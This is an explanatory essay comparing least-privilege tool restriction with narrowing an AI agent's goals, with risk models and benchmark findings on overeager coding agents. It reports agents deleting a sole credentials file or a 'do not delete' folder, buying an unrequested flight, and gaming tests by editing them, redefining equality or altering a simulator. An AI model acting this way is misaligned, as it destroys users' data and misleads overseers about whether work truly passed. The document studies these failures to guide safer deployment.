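# Restricting what AI agents can do instead of narrowing their goals: least privilege and unstated constraints

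## Least privilege and the constraints users leave unstated

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. The model proposes a step, such as a shell command, a file edit or a web request, and the software around it runs the step and returns the result. The model then proposes the next step. People who give tasks to agents leave most of the limits on those tasks unstated. One response is to apply least privilege, a computer security rule that gives a program or user only the permissions its job needs, because an agent cannot overstep with a tool it does not have. Another response is to give the agent a smaller job.

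Even a simple request can leave important constraints unstated. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a folder of five files and a casual request to clean it up. Two of the files are trash, and two more, a readme and some notes, belong to a project. The fifth has a name that makes it look like a leftover, but it holds the only copy of the credentials for a live database. A careful agent would delete the two trash files and ask about the rest, but three of the four agents in the example destroyed the credentials.

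The user asked for a tidy folder and nothing more. Written out, the same user's expectations might run like this:

- Delete the two trash files and no others.
- Keep the project files where they are and under the same names, because other programs may look for them there.
- Do not open the credentials file, copy its contents into a log or use them to sign in anywhere.
- Leave every other folder on the machine alone, backups included.
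- Do not upload the files to an online service, whether to save space or to find out what they are.
- Do not publish the folder to a shared code repository, where other people could read the passwords.
- Do not install a clean-up program or schedule one to run every night.

Each item on this incomplete list is an unstated constraint, a limit the user expects the agent to respect without being told. An item belongs on the list if violating it would be roughly what *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) defines as overeagerness, which is acting beyond what a reasonable user would expect from an agent that is still trying to achieve the user's goal. The paper distinguishes this from sabotage, in which the agent works toward some other goal.

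An agent that crosses one of these lines takes an out-of-scope action, meaning an action of a kind, or on an object, that the user did not authorize. In their measurements, Qu and colleagues count such an action only if it also changes something or reads from a place they marked as sensitive beforehand, so listing the files in the folder does not count. They treat anything the prompt permits "explicitly or implicitly" as authorized, and nearly all the difficulty is in determining what it permits implicitly.

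Researchers had noticed the problem of unstated constraints before language models could run shell commands. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that must carry a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalize breaking it, but the robot could damage too many other things to list, from electrical sockets to the walls. They write that the designer really wants something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, call these "implicit safety constraints" and judge that spelling them all out is "labor-intensive and brittle".

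### Two views of where the constraints come from

The list above has a length, and two things about the situation might set it.

An agent's action space is everything it can do in its setting, given its tools, credentials and network access. An agent with a shell on the user's laptop can delete whatever the user can delete, read passwords stored there and reach the internet. An agent with only two tools, one that lists a folder and one that moves a file from it to the trash, can do very little of that.

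The second is goal breadth, which is the number of objects, subtasks and outcomes a task covers and the length of time it spans. For example, "Get this project ready for a new team" is a broader task than tidying five files because it covers the documentation, the code and people's access rights, and may take several weeks.

The action-space view is the hypothesis that the number of unstated constraints on a task depends mainly on the actions available to the agent and only weakly on how broad its goal is. The goal-breadth view is the same hypothesis with the two factors swapped.

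Changing either the agent's tools or the request, while keeping the other fixed, would distinguish the two views. If the action-space view is right, taking away the shell and the network should remove most lines from the folder list, while narrowing the request to "delete the scratch file" should remove few. If the goal-breadth view is right, the shorter request should remove most of them. The folder list is weak evidence for the action-space view. Most of its lines forbid something that only a shell or a network connection makes possible, but the list was invented for one small task. A list for the handover would include limits that have little to do with tools, such as what to promise the new team and whose unfinished work to leave alone.

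Narrowing an agent's goal might also lengthen the list of things it must not do. Lim and Neo have a judge model score how far an agent's actions went past the user's mandate, and a narrow mandate is easier to exceed than a wide one. A request to get a whole program working again plausibly covers edits to many files, while a request to repair one test covers edits to few. If the agent keeps the same tools, more of what it can do is then out of scope. A defender of the goal-breadth view can reply that the extra prohibitions are easier to infer from a precise request. That may well be true, but it concerns how often agents break constraints, not how many there are.

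Any such count depends on how finely the items are divided. "Delete nothing but the trash" is one sentence, but it covers every other file on the disk, so a comparison is fair only if both lists are divided the same way. A count also doesn't measure severity. Amodei and colleagues describe an agent that can only press, or not press, a button that cuts the power to a million houses, so even a very small action space can allow serious harm.

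The published arguments closest to each view do not go as far. Amodei and colleagues suggest several ways to limit side effects, including penalizing influence so that an agent avoids positions from which it could easily do damage. For example, they would rather keep a cleaning robot with a full bucket of water away from delicate electronics, even if it does not plan to use the water there. This resembles restricting the action space, but it concerns the potential for damage and makes no claim about the number of constraints. Safin and Balta (2026) distinguish agency, what a system can do, from autonomy, how much it does without human involvement. They also support restricting actions, but on the grounds that people catch fewer errors as autonomy rises, so reliable operation requires tighter limits on agency.

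On the other side, *Task AGI*, an encyclopedia entry on the AI Alignment Forum, considers an artificial general intelligence (a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work) that only carries out orders of limited scope. The entry suggests that describing how to carry out one such order safely "might be simpler" than describing everything people value. Of the texts here, it comes closest to the goal-breadth view, but its claim is hedged. It also compares a single task with all human values, a far wider gap than the one between tidying a folder and handing over a project.

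The same entry notes that a developer could limit such a system's power to what its tasks require. Yudkowsky similarly suggests in *Limited AGI* that activities of limited scope may need only limited material and cognitive powers. If so, narrow goals and small action spaces will tend to occur together. A product that only tidies folders will usually also have few tools, so we couldn't tell from its good record whether the narrow goal or the small set of tools was responsible.

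### A narrow wish and a machine with vast means

The best-known illustration that a narrow goal can need many constraints is a thought experiment that doesn't involve AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes an Outcome Pump, a device containing a tiny time machine that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. The device cannot break the laws of physics, and it suffers a mechanical failure if the outcome is too improbable, but otherwise it can bring about the outcome by any means.

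Suppose a device can make some futures more likely than others. Its owner is in a wheelchair outside a burning building, and the owner's mother is inside. The device does not take English, so the owner shows it a photograph of her and sets it to favor futures in which she is farther from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky, which satisfies the setting. If the owner then rules out explosions, she falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck instead. Each added restriction prevents one bad outcome but leaves others possible, and a wish that prevented them all would have to include the owner's judgment of every way events could unfold.

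Getting one woman out of one burning building within a few minutes is a very narrow goal. It still requires many constraints, and Yudkowsky attributes some of them to the device's power. A more powerful device could maximize her distance from the building with a nuclear weapon, or by flinging her out of the Solar System. Nobody needs to rule out either action for a firefighter, who can do neither.

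There are two reasons for that. A firefighter has no nuclear weapon, and also would not want to use one, because he or she shares the owner's concern that the mother should live. The Outcome Pump differs from a human rescuer in both respects, so the example shows that a narrow goal may need many constraints, but not that the means are the reason it needs so many. Yudkowsky's own conclusion, that no wish is safe unless it contains the whole of human morality, fits neither view neatly. He also writes that it is harder to foresee which values will matter "especially" when a wish is longer-term or wider-range than this rescue, which supports the view that goal breadth matters.

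The device in the story has an Emergency Regret Button, and its makers built in a huge penalty for any future in which the owner presses it. As the owner reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills them. The makers had added the safeguard to the device's goal, as one more outcome to avoid, without limiting what the device could do to achieve that goal.

In a 2024 note, Yudkowsky objects to reading the Outcome Pump essay as a prediction that advanced AI would fail to understand what people want; he writes that his subject was how complex human values are. Unlike the Outcome Pump, a present-day language model can often say quite well what a user would mind. An agent therefore may or may not break a given unstated constraint, and the risk of error depends on both how many such constraints there are and how often the agent breaks them.

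In a more ordinary case, from OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine a user outside Japan who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user finds out too late for a refund. The task was already very narrow. If the payment tool had worked only at grocery shops, the assistant could still have bought the wrong flour, but the user would not have needed a rule about flights. The paper also mentions other kinds of remedy, including a more reliable model and a deployer who requires explicit approval before the assistant acts.

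### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege is half a century old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) wrote that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their paper is about unauthorized use of shared computers, including by intruders, but the first reason they give for the principle is that it limits the damage from "an accident or error". They add that it makes improper uses of privilege less likely and leaves investigators fewer programs to audit when someone does misuse a privilege. An agent that deletes a credentials file during a clean-up causes the kind of accident they had in mind, even though no attacker is involved.

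A companion principle in the same paper, fail-safe defaults, applies even more directly to limits that nobody wrote down. It holds that the system should refuse access unless someone has granted it. Saltzer and Schroeder reason that in any large system the designers will give some objects too little thought. A list of prohibitions leaves a forgotten object open, and the gap may go unnoticed for a long time, whereas a list of permissions keeps it closed until somebody complains, which happens soon. Like those designers, the user of the folder agent did not think of everything. She forgot the old credentials file, so no prohibition of hers would have covered it.

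Least privilege easily handles several items on the list, because tidying the folder does not require access to the internet, the code repository or the power to schedule programs. But tidying does require the power to delete files in the folder, and the credentials are stored there. To protect them by permissions alone, someone would have to grant deletion file by file, which would mean first working out which files are trash, and that is most of the work of tidying.

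Another limit of permissions is that they cover only what an agent may do directly, while its authority covers every effect it can bring about, including through other programs and people. If a synchronization program mirrors the folder to three colleagues' laptops, an agent with permission to delete a file in the folder also has the authority to delete the colleagues' copies.

Three mechanisms put least privilege into practice for agents:

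- A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses a process can reach.
- A scoped credential is a key or token that works only for named operations, objects or periods.
- A permission gate is a check, by a person or a model, that must approve an action before it runs.

All of them have forerunners in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, which defines complete isolation between compartments, an unforgeable ticket that gives its holder access to one object, and a rule that allows for human judgment before access is granted. Users now want to hand over more. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes coding tools whose settings range from confirming every action, through automatic approval of low-risk edits, to full autonomy with or without a sandbox. It observes that an agent's action space expands as human review shrinks,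 and that the trend in practice is toward autonomy.

The choice between restricting actions and narrowing goals falls largely to the deployer, which Shavit and colleagues define as the party that builds and operates the system around the model. The deployer decides which tools the model can call. Users supply the goals, but the deployer can shape those too, by building a product for a single use or splitting long jobs into short ones. Ideally it would restrict the tools and narrow the goals. But suppose the company behind the folder agent has engineering time for only one change. It can remove the agent's access to the shell, the network and the stored passwords and let users ask for what they like, or it can leave the tools alone and accept only short, narrow requests. Which change would prevent more harm, and how much useful work would users lose by it?

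## Why removing actions could remove constraints

A simple formal model shows how, and under what conditions, restricting the folder agent's tools could prevent more harm than narrowing its request. Let R(A) be the set of things an agent with actions A can change, and let I(g) be the set of things its goal g asks it to change. The agent needs a constraint for everything in R(A) but not in I(g), because it could change those things without being asked to. Secrecy counts as something an agent can change, since uploading a password file ends the file's secrecy.

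Suppose there are n such constraints and the agent breaks each one independently with probability p. It keeps all of them with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that it breaks at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

### An example with 40 constraints

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the folder agent has a shell with which it can change 42 things, and the user wants it to change only the two trash files. That leaves 40 constraints. If p is 0.5%, the agent breaks at least one of them in 18.2% of tasks.

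The company behind the agent could replace the shell with tools that only list the folder and move its files to the trash. That would still leave the other three files exposed, along with three programs that stop working if those files disappear, for a total of six things. Or the company could keep the shell and accept only requests as narrow as "delete the scratch file". Suppose these requests are clear enough to halve p.

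| Change | Constraints (n) | Chance of breaking each (p) | Chance of at least one violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0.5% | 18.2% |
| Fewer tools | 6 | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Narrower request | 40 | 0.25% | 9.5% |
| Request clear enough to match fewer tools | 40 | 0.075% | 3.0% |

Narrowing the request would have to make p about 6.7 times smaller to reduce the risk as much as the smaller set of tools does. That factor is roughly 40 divided by 6, because the chance of a violation is close to n times p when that product is small. Restricting actions therefore reduces the risk more if it shrinks n by a larger factor than narrowing the goal shrinks p. Narrowing can also add a constraint. If the user asks to delete only one of the two trash files, keeping the other becomes the 41st constraint, which raises the chance of a violation from 9.5% to 9.8% if p stays the same.

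The model favors the action-space view by construction. The goal affects n only through I(g), which is small compared with everything a shell can reach, so n depends almost entirely on the tools. Someone who holds the goal-breadth view should reject that assumption, and several of the model's other assumptions are also open to doubt.

### Assumptions that favor narrowing the goal

An agent is probably more likely to damage the things it works on than things elsewhere on the machine. Suppose p, the chance of a violation for each thing, is 3% for the six things in or near the folder and 0.1% for the other 34. The chance of at least one violation is then 19.5%. Removing the shell protects the 34 distant things but only lowers the risk to 16.7%, whereas halving every p lowers it to 10.2%. The easiest tools to remove are the ones the task doesn't need, but they may not cause most of the violations.

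A broad goal can also add constraints. An agent that hands over a project to a new team has to change a hundred documents and access rights, and the user cares how it changes them. Let r be the number of things the agent can change, i the number of those that the goal covers, and m the number of unstated limits on how to change each of these. If each thing outside the goal carries one constraint, the total is (r − i) + mi, which equals r + (m − 1)i. A broader goal therefore adds constraints if m is greater than one, removes them if m is less than one, and leaves the total unchanged if m is exactly one.

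With r = 145, i = 100 and m = 2, for example, there are 245 constraints. The company can't take away the ability to change the hundred things the job requires, so restricting actions can remove at most 45 constraints. Cutting the job down to five things removes 95. The dispute between the two views is therefore partly about m and partly about what share of the things an agent can change are required for its job. The job requires two of 42 for the folder agent with a shell, and most of them for the handover agent.

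The risk also depends on how long the agent works. If the 0.5% applies to a ten-hour job and builds up evenly, the agent breaks each constraint with a probability of about 0.05% an hour. A one-hour job with all 40 constraints then carries a risk of 2.0%, lower than the 3.0% after removing tools. But ten one-hour jobs together carry a risk of 18.1%, almost exactly the original figure, so the shorter job is a gain only if nobody needs the other nine hours of work. Splitting a long task into short ones helps only if something else improves, for example if a person checks the results between jobs or the agent makes fewer mistakes per hour in short sessions.

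Finally, violations may not be independent. An agent that misreads "clean up" as "erase" may break many constraints at once. In the extreme case, it breaks all of them or none, and the chance of at least one violation is 0.5% whether there are 40 constraints or six. Removing tools then doesn't change that chance, while halving p halves it. Removing tools still limits the damage, because a misreading breaks six constraints instead of 40. Whether or not violations are independent, the expected number per task is n times p, which is 0.2 at the start, 0.1 with the narrower request and 0.03 with fewer tools.

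### The worst case and the average case

One advantage of removing actions doesn't depend on any of these numbers: it can never make the worst possible outcome worse.

A plan is any course of action open to the agent, including doing nothing, and its loss is the greatest harm that could follow from it. If the company removes some actions from A, leaving a smaller set B, every plan that uses only actions in B was already available under A. The worst plan under B is therefore also a plan under A, so its loss cannot exceed that of the worst plan under A.

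This holds even if the company removes a safety feature such as an undo command, because the worst plan under A already leaves it unused. The same argument shows that removing actions can never raise the most good the agent could do, because the best plan under B was also available under A. The proof assumes that everything else stays the same, so the comparison no longer applies if users get annoyed with the restricted agent and switch to one with full access to their laptops.

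The average outcome is different, because an agent that loses one action may take another in its place. Suppose the folder agent can either move a file to the trash, where the user can get it back, or delete it permanently. It picks the wrong file 10% of the time. A wrong file in the trash causes the user one unit of trouble, and a wrong file deleted permanently causes 100. With both options available, the agent uses the trash 95% of the time, so the expected loss per file is 0.10 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100), or about 0.6.

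Now the company removes the trash tool. The agent deletes permanently in 60% of cases and stops to ask in the rest, which we assume does no harm. The expected loss becomes 0.60 × 0.10 × 100 = 6. The worst case is still the loss of an important file, valued at 100, but the expected loss is ten times higher than before. Removing the trash tool would have reduced the expected loss only if the agent then deleted permanently in less than about 6% of cases. Removing permanent deletion instead, and keeping the trash tool, would have cut the expected loss to 0.1.

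Expected loss cannot rise if the agent replaces each removed action with something no more harmful, such as stopping. A deployer should therefore remove the destructive way of doing something before the reversible one, and should check what the agent does when it gets stuck. In the earlier example, fewer tools gave a risk of 3.0%, assuming p stayed at 0.5%. If the agent looks for ways around the missing shell, and p on the remaining six constraints rises to more than about 3.3 times its old value, the narrower request would have been the better choice.

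### Objectives that leave things out

The exposure model treats each violation as an accident, but an agent that pursues an incomplete objective hard enough may break constraints because doing so helps it meet that objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world by a list of attributes that a person values, and gives a robot an objective that mentions only some of them. It assumes that the person always prefers more of each attribute, that limited resources force trade-offs between them, that each attribute has a lowest possible value, and that the robot optimizes its objective completely. If the robot settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its lowest value, because the robot could convert anything above that into more of what its objective mentions. Showing that this is also bad for the person requires a further condition,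 roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under that condition, complete optimization pushes the person's utility below any given level, provided that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The paper also proves that the problem disappears if the robot has to leave the unmentioned attributes as they were and its objective values the rest as the person does. An ideal restriction on actions would keep the unmentioned attributes unchanged, but the paper notes that it is difficult to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

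The harm from optimizing an incomplete objective depends heavily on how far the omitted attributes can fall. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two attributes, happiness and beauty, whose sum is the true value. An optimizer that counts only happiness ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss if it started with three units of each, but a slight gain if it started with two of each, because beauty had only two units to lose. Neth concludes that the condition used by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is too weak to guarantee a loss in such cases. He also finds it too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. A backup or a write-protected folder similarly limits the loss an agent can cause, even if the agent's objective never mentions the files.

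A floor helps less when the damage falls on the things the agent is supposed to change. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose objectives include every attribute that people care about but weigh them differently than people do. In its example, an agent that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction may give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals. How bad the result can get depends on which combinations are possible, and the proof shows only that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Taking away tools the restaurant doesn't need would not prevent this failure, which corresponds to the limits counted by m, on how the agent does what it was asked to do.

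Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come closer to comparing the two remedies directly. Under assumptions that include little or no similarity in value between different kinds of outcome, they prove that a fixed objective safe enough for an extremely capable agent would have to contain a prohibitive amount of information about what its designer wants. They also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount can make even a poorly informed objective useful. In their proof, a penalty limits how hard the agent optimizes by keeping its behavior close to a harmless baseline. All the agent's tools remain available, so the result does not directly support restricting actions.

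In their example, a coding agent for an electricity grid is rewarded for reducing outages and for writing code that passes simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The operator could easily deny the agent write access to the simulator, but the thresholds are harder to protect if adjusting them is part of its job.

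### Permission and authority

R(A) contains everything an agent can change, directly or indirectly, so it measures authority rather than permission. The distinction in this form comes from Mark Miller's work on capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and give their holder access to it. His doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), describes two programs, Alice and Bob, and a system file that lists user accounts. Alice has permission to write to the file. Bob doesn't, but he has permission to send Alice messages, and she writes whatever he asks her to, so he has the authority to write to the file. An administrator could look up both programs' permissions, but Bob's authority also depends on Alice doing as he asks, which no list of permissions contains.

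This makes authority hard to measure. Miller notes that checking Bob's current permissions is easy but unsafe, because the check misses the route through Alice. Working out exactly what Bob could ever bring about is intractable, because it depends on the behavior of every program along the way. An administrator can safely overestimate Bob's authority by assuming that programs will use every path open to them, but that would forbid many harmless arrangements. Accounting for the known behavior of some programs gives a tighter estimate that is still safe. Ten years later, *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) formally defined these informal notions for a small programming language.

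Miller also thought it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege meant least permission or least authority, and wrote that the difference between them is "enormous". It can be for AI agents. A shell is one item on a list of tools, but it can run any program installed on the machine, and usually new ones that the agent writes itself. A browser is similar, since an agent can use the same click tool to open a page, post a comment or place an order. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that browser agents work through clicks and keystrokes, and that it makes no sense to write security rules at that level. A tool for messaging colleagues puts the agent in Bob's position, because it can bring about whatever the colleagues are willing to do when asked. They may refuse, so the estimate of the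 agent's authority should take their behavior into account.

Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, measured how far the list of tools and the real reach of an agent can diverge. They drew up a list of 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of credentials, and determined which ones three coding agents could bring about in each of their modes. Two of the agents have a planning mode meant to be more restrictive than normal operation:

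| Agent | Outcomes in normal operation | What planning mode removes | Outcomes in planning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 537 | The main agent's file-editing tool | 537 |
| Gemini CLI | 552 | The shell | 76 |

OpenCode's restriction left every outcome within the agent's reach, because the agent could still edit files through the shell. Google's Gemini CLI restriction removed the shell and 86% of the outcomes the agent could reach. An outcome becomes unreachable only when every route to it is gone, so removing nine tools out of ten may remove very few constraints or nearly all of them. These figures count all possible outcomes equally, regardless of harm or likelihood, and the number still reachable would be higher if a route had been missed.

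The third agent, OpenAI's Codex, shows how requiring approval for actions differs from removing them. With full access, it can reach all 599 outcomes. In the modes that ask for approval, it can still reach 597, but 279 of those require a second participant, either the user or a reviewing model. In the exposure model, approval leaves n almost unchanged and lowers p by an amount that depends on how well the reviewer judges.

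### When several agents work together

Adding agents to a system can make it possible for them to do things together that none could do alone, and checking each agent's permissions separately would miss this. Suppose one agent can read the credentials file but has no network access, and another has network access but cannot read the file. Neither can leak the credentials alone, but they can do so together if the first can leave a note where the second will read it.

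*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a way to screen for such combinations. The method draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages, provided their permitted actions are far enough apart to matter. Distance depends on the organization's structure. Two resources that have only the whole company in common score 0.5, two in the same division score 0.125, and each further shared level divides the score by four. The score is multiplied by up to two for sensitive resources. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes the permitted actions of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

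This is a conservative measure of exposure, not evidence that any agent has influenced another. Like Miller's easy estimate, which assumes that programs will use every open path, it may make almost all agents appear connected in a company where most can message each other. The company can reduce the number of apparent connections by raising the distance at which an arrow counts, but it might then miss a short path that does cause harm.

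Some agents also create helper agents, which often inherit everything their parent can do. Chen and colleagues found that OpenCode's Explore helper, which is meant to search code, could bring about all 537 outcomes by itself, while a comparable helper in Gemini CLI could only read. A helper that can do everything its parent can adds no new constraints, but it is another agent that might break the existing ones.

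The obvious remedy is to reduce authority each time one agent delegates to another. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a design in which a parent agent can delegate only part of its authority, and agents outside the delegation chain cannot use that authority even if they can exchange messages with agents inside it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends the same rule for work that agents pass to people through an online marketplace.

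Such a rule limits what the recipient gains from the handover, but not what it could already do. If Alice has her own permission to write to the accounts file, Bob only needs to ask her to do it, without delegating anything to her. *AGENTCAP*'s principle that communication does not imply authority is therefore true only of what Miller would call permission. To limit Bob's authority as well, the deployer has to restrict what Alice can do, restrict what Bob can ask, or make Alice check whether she should carry out the request.

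## Experiments that vary the instruction, the tools or the permissions

In the exposure model, an agent's tools largely determine how many constraints it could break, but finding out how often it breaks them requires observing agents at work. Three benchmarks measure how often agents break constraints when the wording of the request, the software around the model or the agent's access to files changes. None varies how broad the goal is, so they test remedies more directly than they test the two views.

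### One task in 32 wordings

Ji and colleagues built the UnderSpecBench benchmark from 69 routine tasks on software systems, such as deleting an old branch of code, restarting a test deployment or silencing a known alert. They based each task on a documented incident, a security flaw or the behavior of a real tool. For each one, they wrote a fully explicit request by hand and made 31 other versions by substituting words, for a total of 2,208 prompts.

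All 32 versions have the same files, tools and correct action. They differ in whether the work takes place in a contained setting or on a shared production system (two levels), how clearly they state the intended action (four levels), and how uniquely they identify its object (four levels). A request to delete "the old one", for example, could refer to any of several branches.

Five combinations of a model and a framework (the software around the model) attempted the tasks. The frameworks were OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex, and the models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. The agents worked in isolated containers and could act without approval. A script compared the state of the system before and after each run. A run was a safe success if the agent made the intended change, did not touch any wrong objects and did not exceed the necessary scope, for instance by using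 a command that deletes too much.

Among runs in which the agent acted, going from the clearest wording to the vaguest (or from a contained setting to a shared one) had these effects:

| What the wording changed | Safe success | Wrong object | Scope exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the object | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Intended action | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
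| Setting | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Requests that were ambiguous about the object led to the most damage. Agents could often recover from a vague description of the action if the object was clear, but when several objects fitted the request, they tended to pick a plausible one and change it. They still acted in about 60% of runs when requests were most ambiguous, compared with 71% when they were clearest.

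These percentages leave out runs in which the agent held back, so they could exaggerate the effect. But multiplying them by the share of runs in which the agent acted gives a similar rise in violations, from about 23% of all runs to 54%. The paper's abstract says that 55.8–67.8% of runs violated at least one boundary, but this range also covers only runs in which the agent acted. Across all runs, the range is 27.0–46.3%. The choice of denominator can also reverse a comparison. OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 had the highest violation rate across all runs, at 46.3%, but one of the lowest among runs in which the agent acted, at about 56%, because it acted in 83% of its runs.

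Naming the object uniquely cut violations by more than half, even though the tools stayed the same. These results support specifying the goal, which is different from narrowing it. Every version of a request called for the same small change, so the goal was equally narrow throughout and the agent could damage the same things. In terms of the model, better wording lowered p but did not change n. The experiment therefore shows that clear requests reduce violations, but it does not show that broad goals create more constraints.

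The setting had almost no effect. Agents acted in 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained setting and 64.0% when it described a shared production system, where mistakes would affect other people and be hard to undo. This was a weaker test than the others because it had only two levels, but it suggests that a deployer can't rely on these agents to limit themselves when mistakes would do more harm.

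### Single objects and shared controls

Ji and colleagues also sorted their tasks into nine groups by what the agent has to operate on. In seven groups, the correct action changes one bounded object, such as a ticket, a branch or a build folder. Agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14.4–37.6% of all runs in these groups. In the other two groups, the agent works through controls that many services share. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control, and 77.2% for infrastructure, which includes capacity limits and alerts.

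This supports the action-space view. All nine groups used the same 32 patterns of wording, so differences in clarity cannot explain the gap. A more likely reason is that one edit to a shared control affects many things at once. Deleting the wrong branch loses one branch, whereas a mistake in a traffic rule can redirect visitors to every service behind it. The request may be just as narrow in both cases, but the agent editing the traffic rule has much more to avoid changing.

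But the groups also differ in their tasks, because the researchers did not test the same task on both a bounded object and a shared control. Shifting traffic between servers may be harder than closing a ticket, or the smallest acceptable change may be harder to recognize. The agents ran some real programs, such as the version-control tool Git, but the larger services were imitations. The infrastructure figure may also rest on few tasks, since the paper lists seven kinds in that group but counts only three in its discussion of limitations.

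An agent that has to silence an alert still needs access to the alerting system, so the remedy would have to be a permission that covers only that alert.

### Written consent and the choice of framework

Another remedy is to write the limits down. Qu and colleagues tested this with 76 pairs of prompts that were identical except that one of each pair included a block of text on the scope of the user's consent. All the agents ran in Claude Code. The table gives the share of runs with at least one out-of-scope action:

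| Model | With consent text | Without consent text |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Removing the text raised the rate by 11.9 to 17.2 percentage points, with the same task and tools. Including it turns some of the unstated constraints into stated ones, which agents break less often, without narrowing the goal or restricting what the agent can do. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found that written limits can also help a model that approves or blocks an agent's actions.

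The effect was much smaller in the main benchmark of 500 scenarios, which vary five features at once, including how explicitly the prompt marks the boundary. With GLM-4.6, the violation rate was 14.4% when the prompt did not mark the boundary and 11.8% when it did so explicitly. With MiniMax-M2.7, the rates were 13.2% and 10.1%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 pairs by hand and treat the larger effect in those pairs as an upper bound for scenarios especially sensitive to consent. Results from the small set are also unstable, since the 21.1% for MiniMax-M2.7 fell to 6.6% when they repeated the test with another random seed.

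The choice of framework made a larger difference. Qu and colleagues ran the same three models on the 500 scenarios in four frameworks:

| Framework | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

With Sonnet, the rate in Claude Code was 25 times the rate in OpenHands. The OpenHands agents' restraint did not seem to reduce task completion much, because they completed 74.8% of tasks, slightly more than the agents in any other framework. That figure excludes some OpenHands runs that reached their time limit.

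A permission gate cannot explain the gap, because the researchers turned off confirmation prompts in OpenHands, Claude Code and Codex CLI for this experiment. The paper nevertheless describes OpenHands as a framework that asks before continuing and attributes its low rates to gating. The OpenHands agents were also able to do damage. In one run, GLM-4.6 deleted a folder of old files without asking, even though the folder's readme was marked "do not delete".

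The frameworks differ in several other ways. Each has its own built-in instructions and tools, and OpenHands had ten minutes per task while the others had five. The researchers needed a separate adapter to record each framework's internal actions, and any violations an adapter missed weren't counted. The gap also varies by type of task. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a different seed, OpenHands agents overstepped in 20.0% of runs on clean-up tasks, compared with 8.0% for Claude Code. There were only 25 such scenarios, but they most resemble the folder example.

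The framework comparison therefore doesn't favor either view, but it shows that p can vary a great deal while an agent keeps most of its abilities. For Sonnet, switching frameworks cut the violation rate by more than a factor of 6.7, the reduction that would have matched removing tools in the earlier example. For GLM-4.6, switching cut the rate by a factor of only 2.8.

All of these rates may be somewhat too high. Two people rechecked 50 runs and found no violations that the scoring script had missed, but they judged that six of the 25 runs it had flagged were acceptable.

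Ji and colleagues' data include a similar comparison on a smaller scale. Codex-5.1-mini asked the user a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, perhaps because Codex provides a tool for asking. The additional questions did not reduce overstepping, which occurred in about 32% of runs in both frameworks. Safe successes were less common in Codex, at 15.5% compared with 25.3% in OpenCode.

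### Stricter prompts and protected tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) provides the closest comparison between an instruction and a permission. It takes programming tasks with unit tests, which are small programs that check whether code produces the expected results, and alters the tests to contradict the written description of the task. For example, the description might imply that a function should return 2, while the test expects 3. An agent that follows the description will fail the test, so an agent that passes must have taken a shortcut.

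The benchmark has 349 tasks based on repairs to real software projects and 103 based on short programming problems. Each comes in one version with a single wrong expected value and another, called "conflicting", with two tests that contradict each other. Zhong and colleagues found four kinds of shortcut:

- editing the tests
- redefining equality so that a comparison always succeeds
- keeping track of earlier calls so that the same input can give different results
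- recognizing a particular test and writing in the answer it expects

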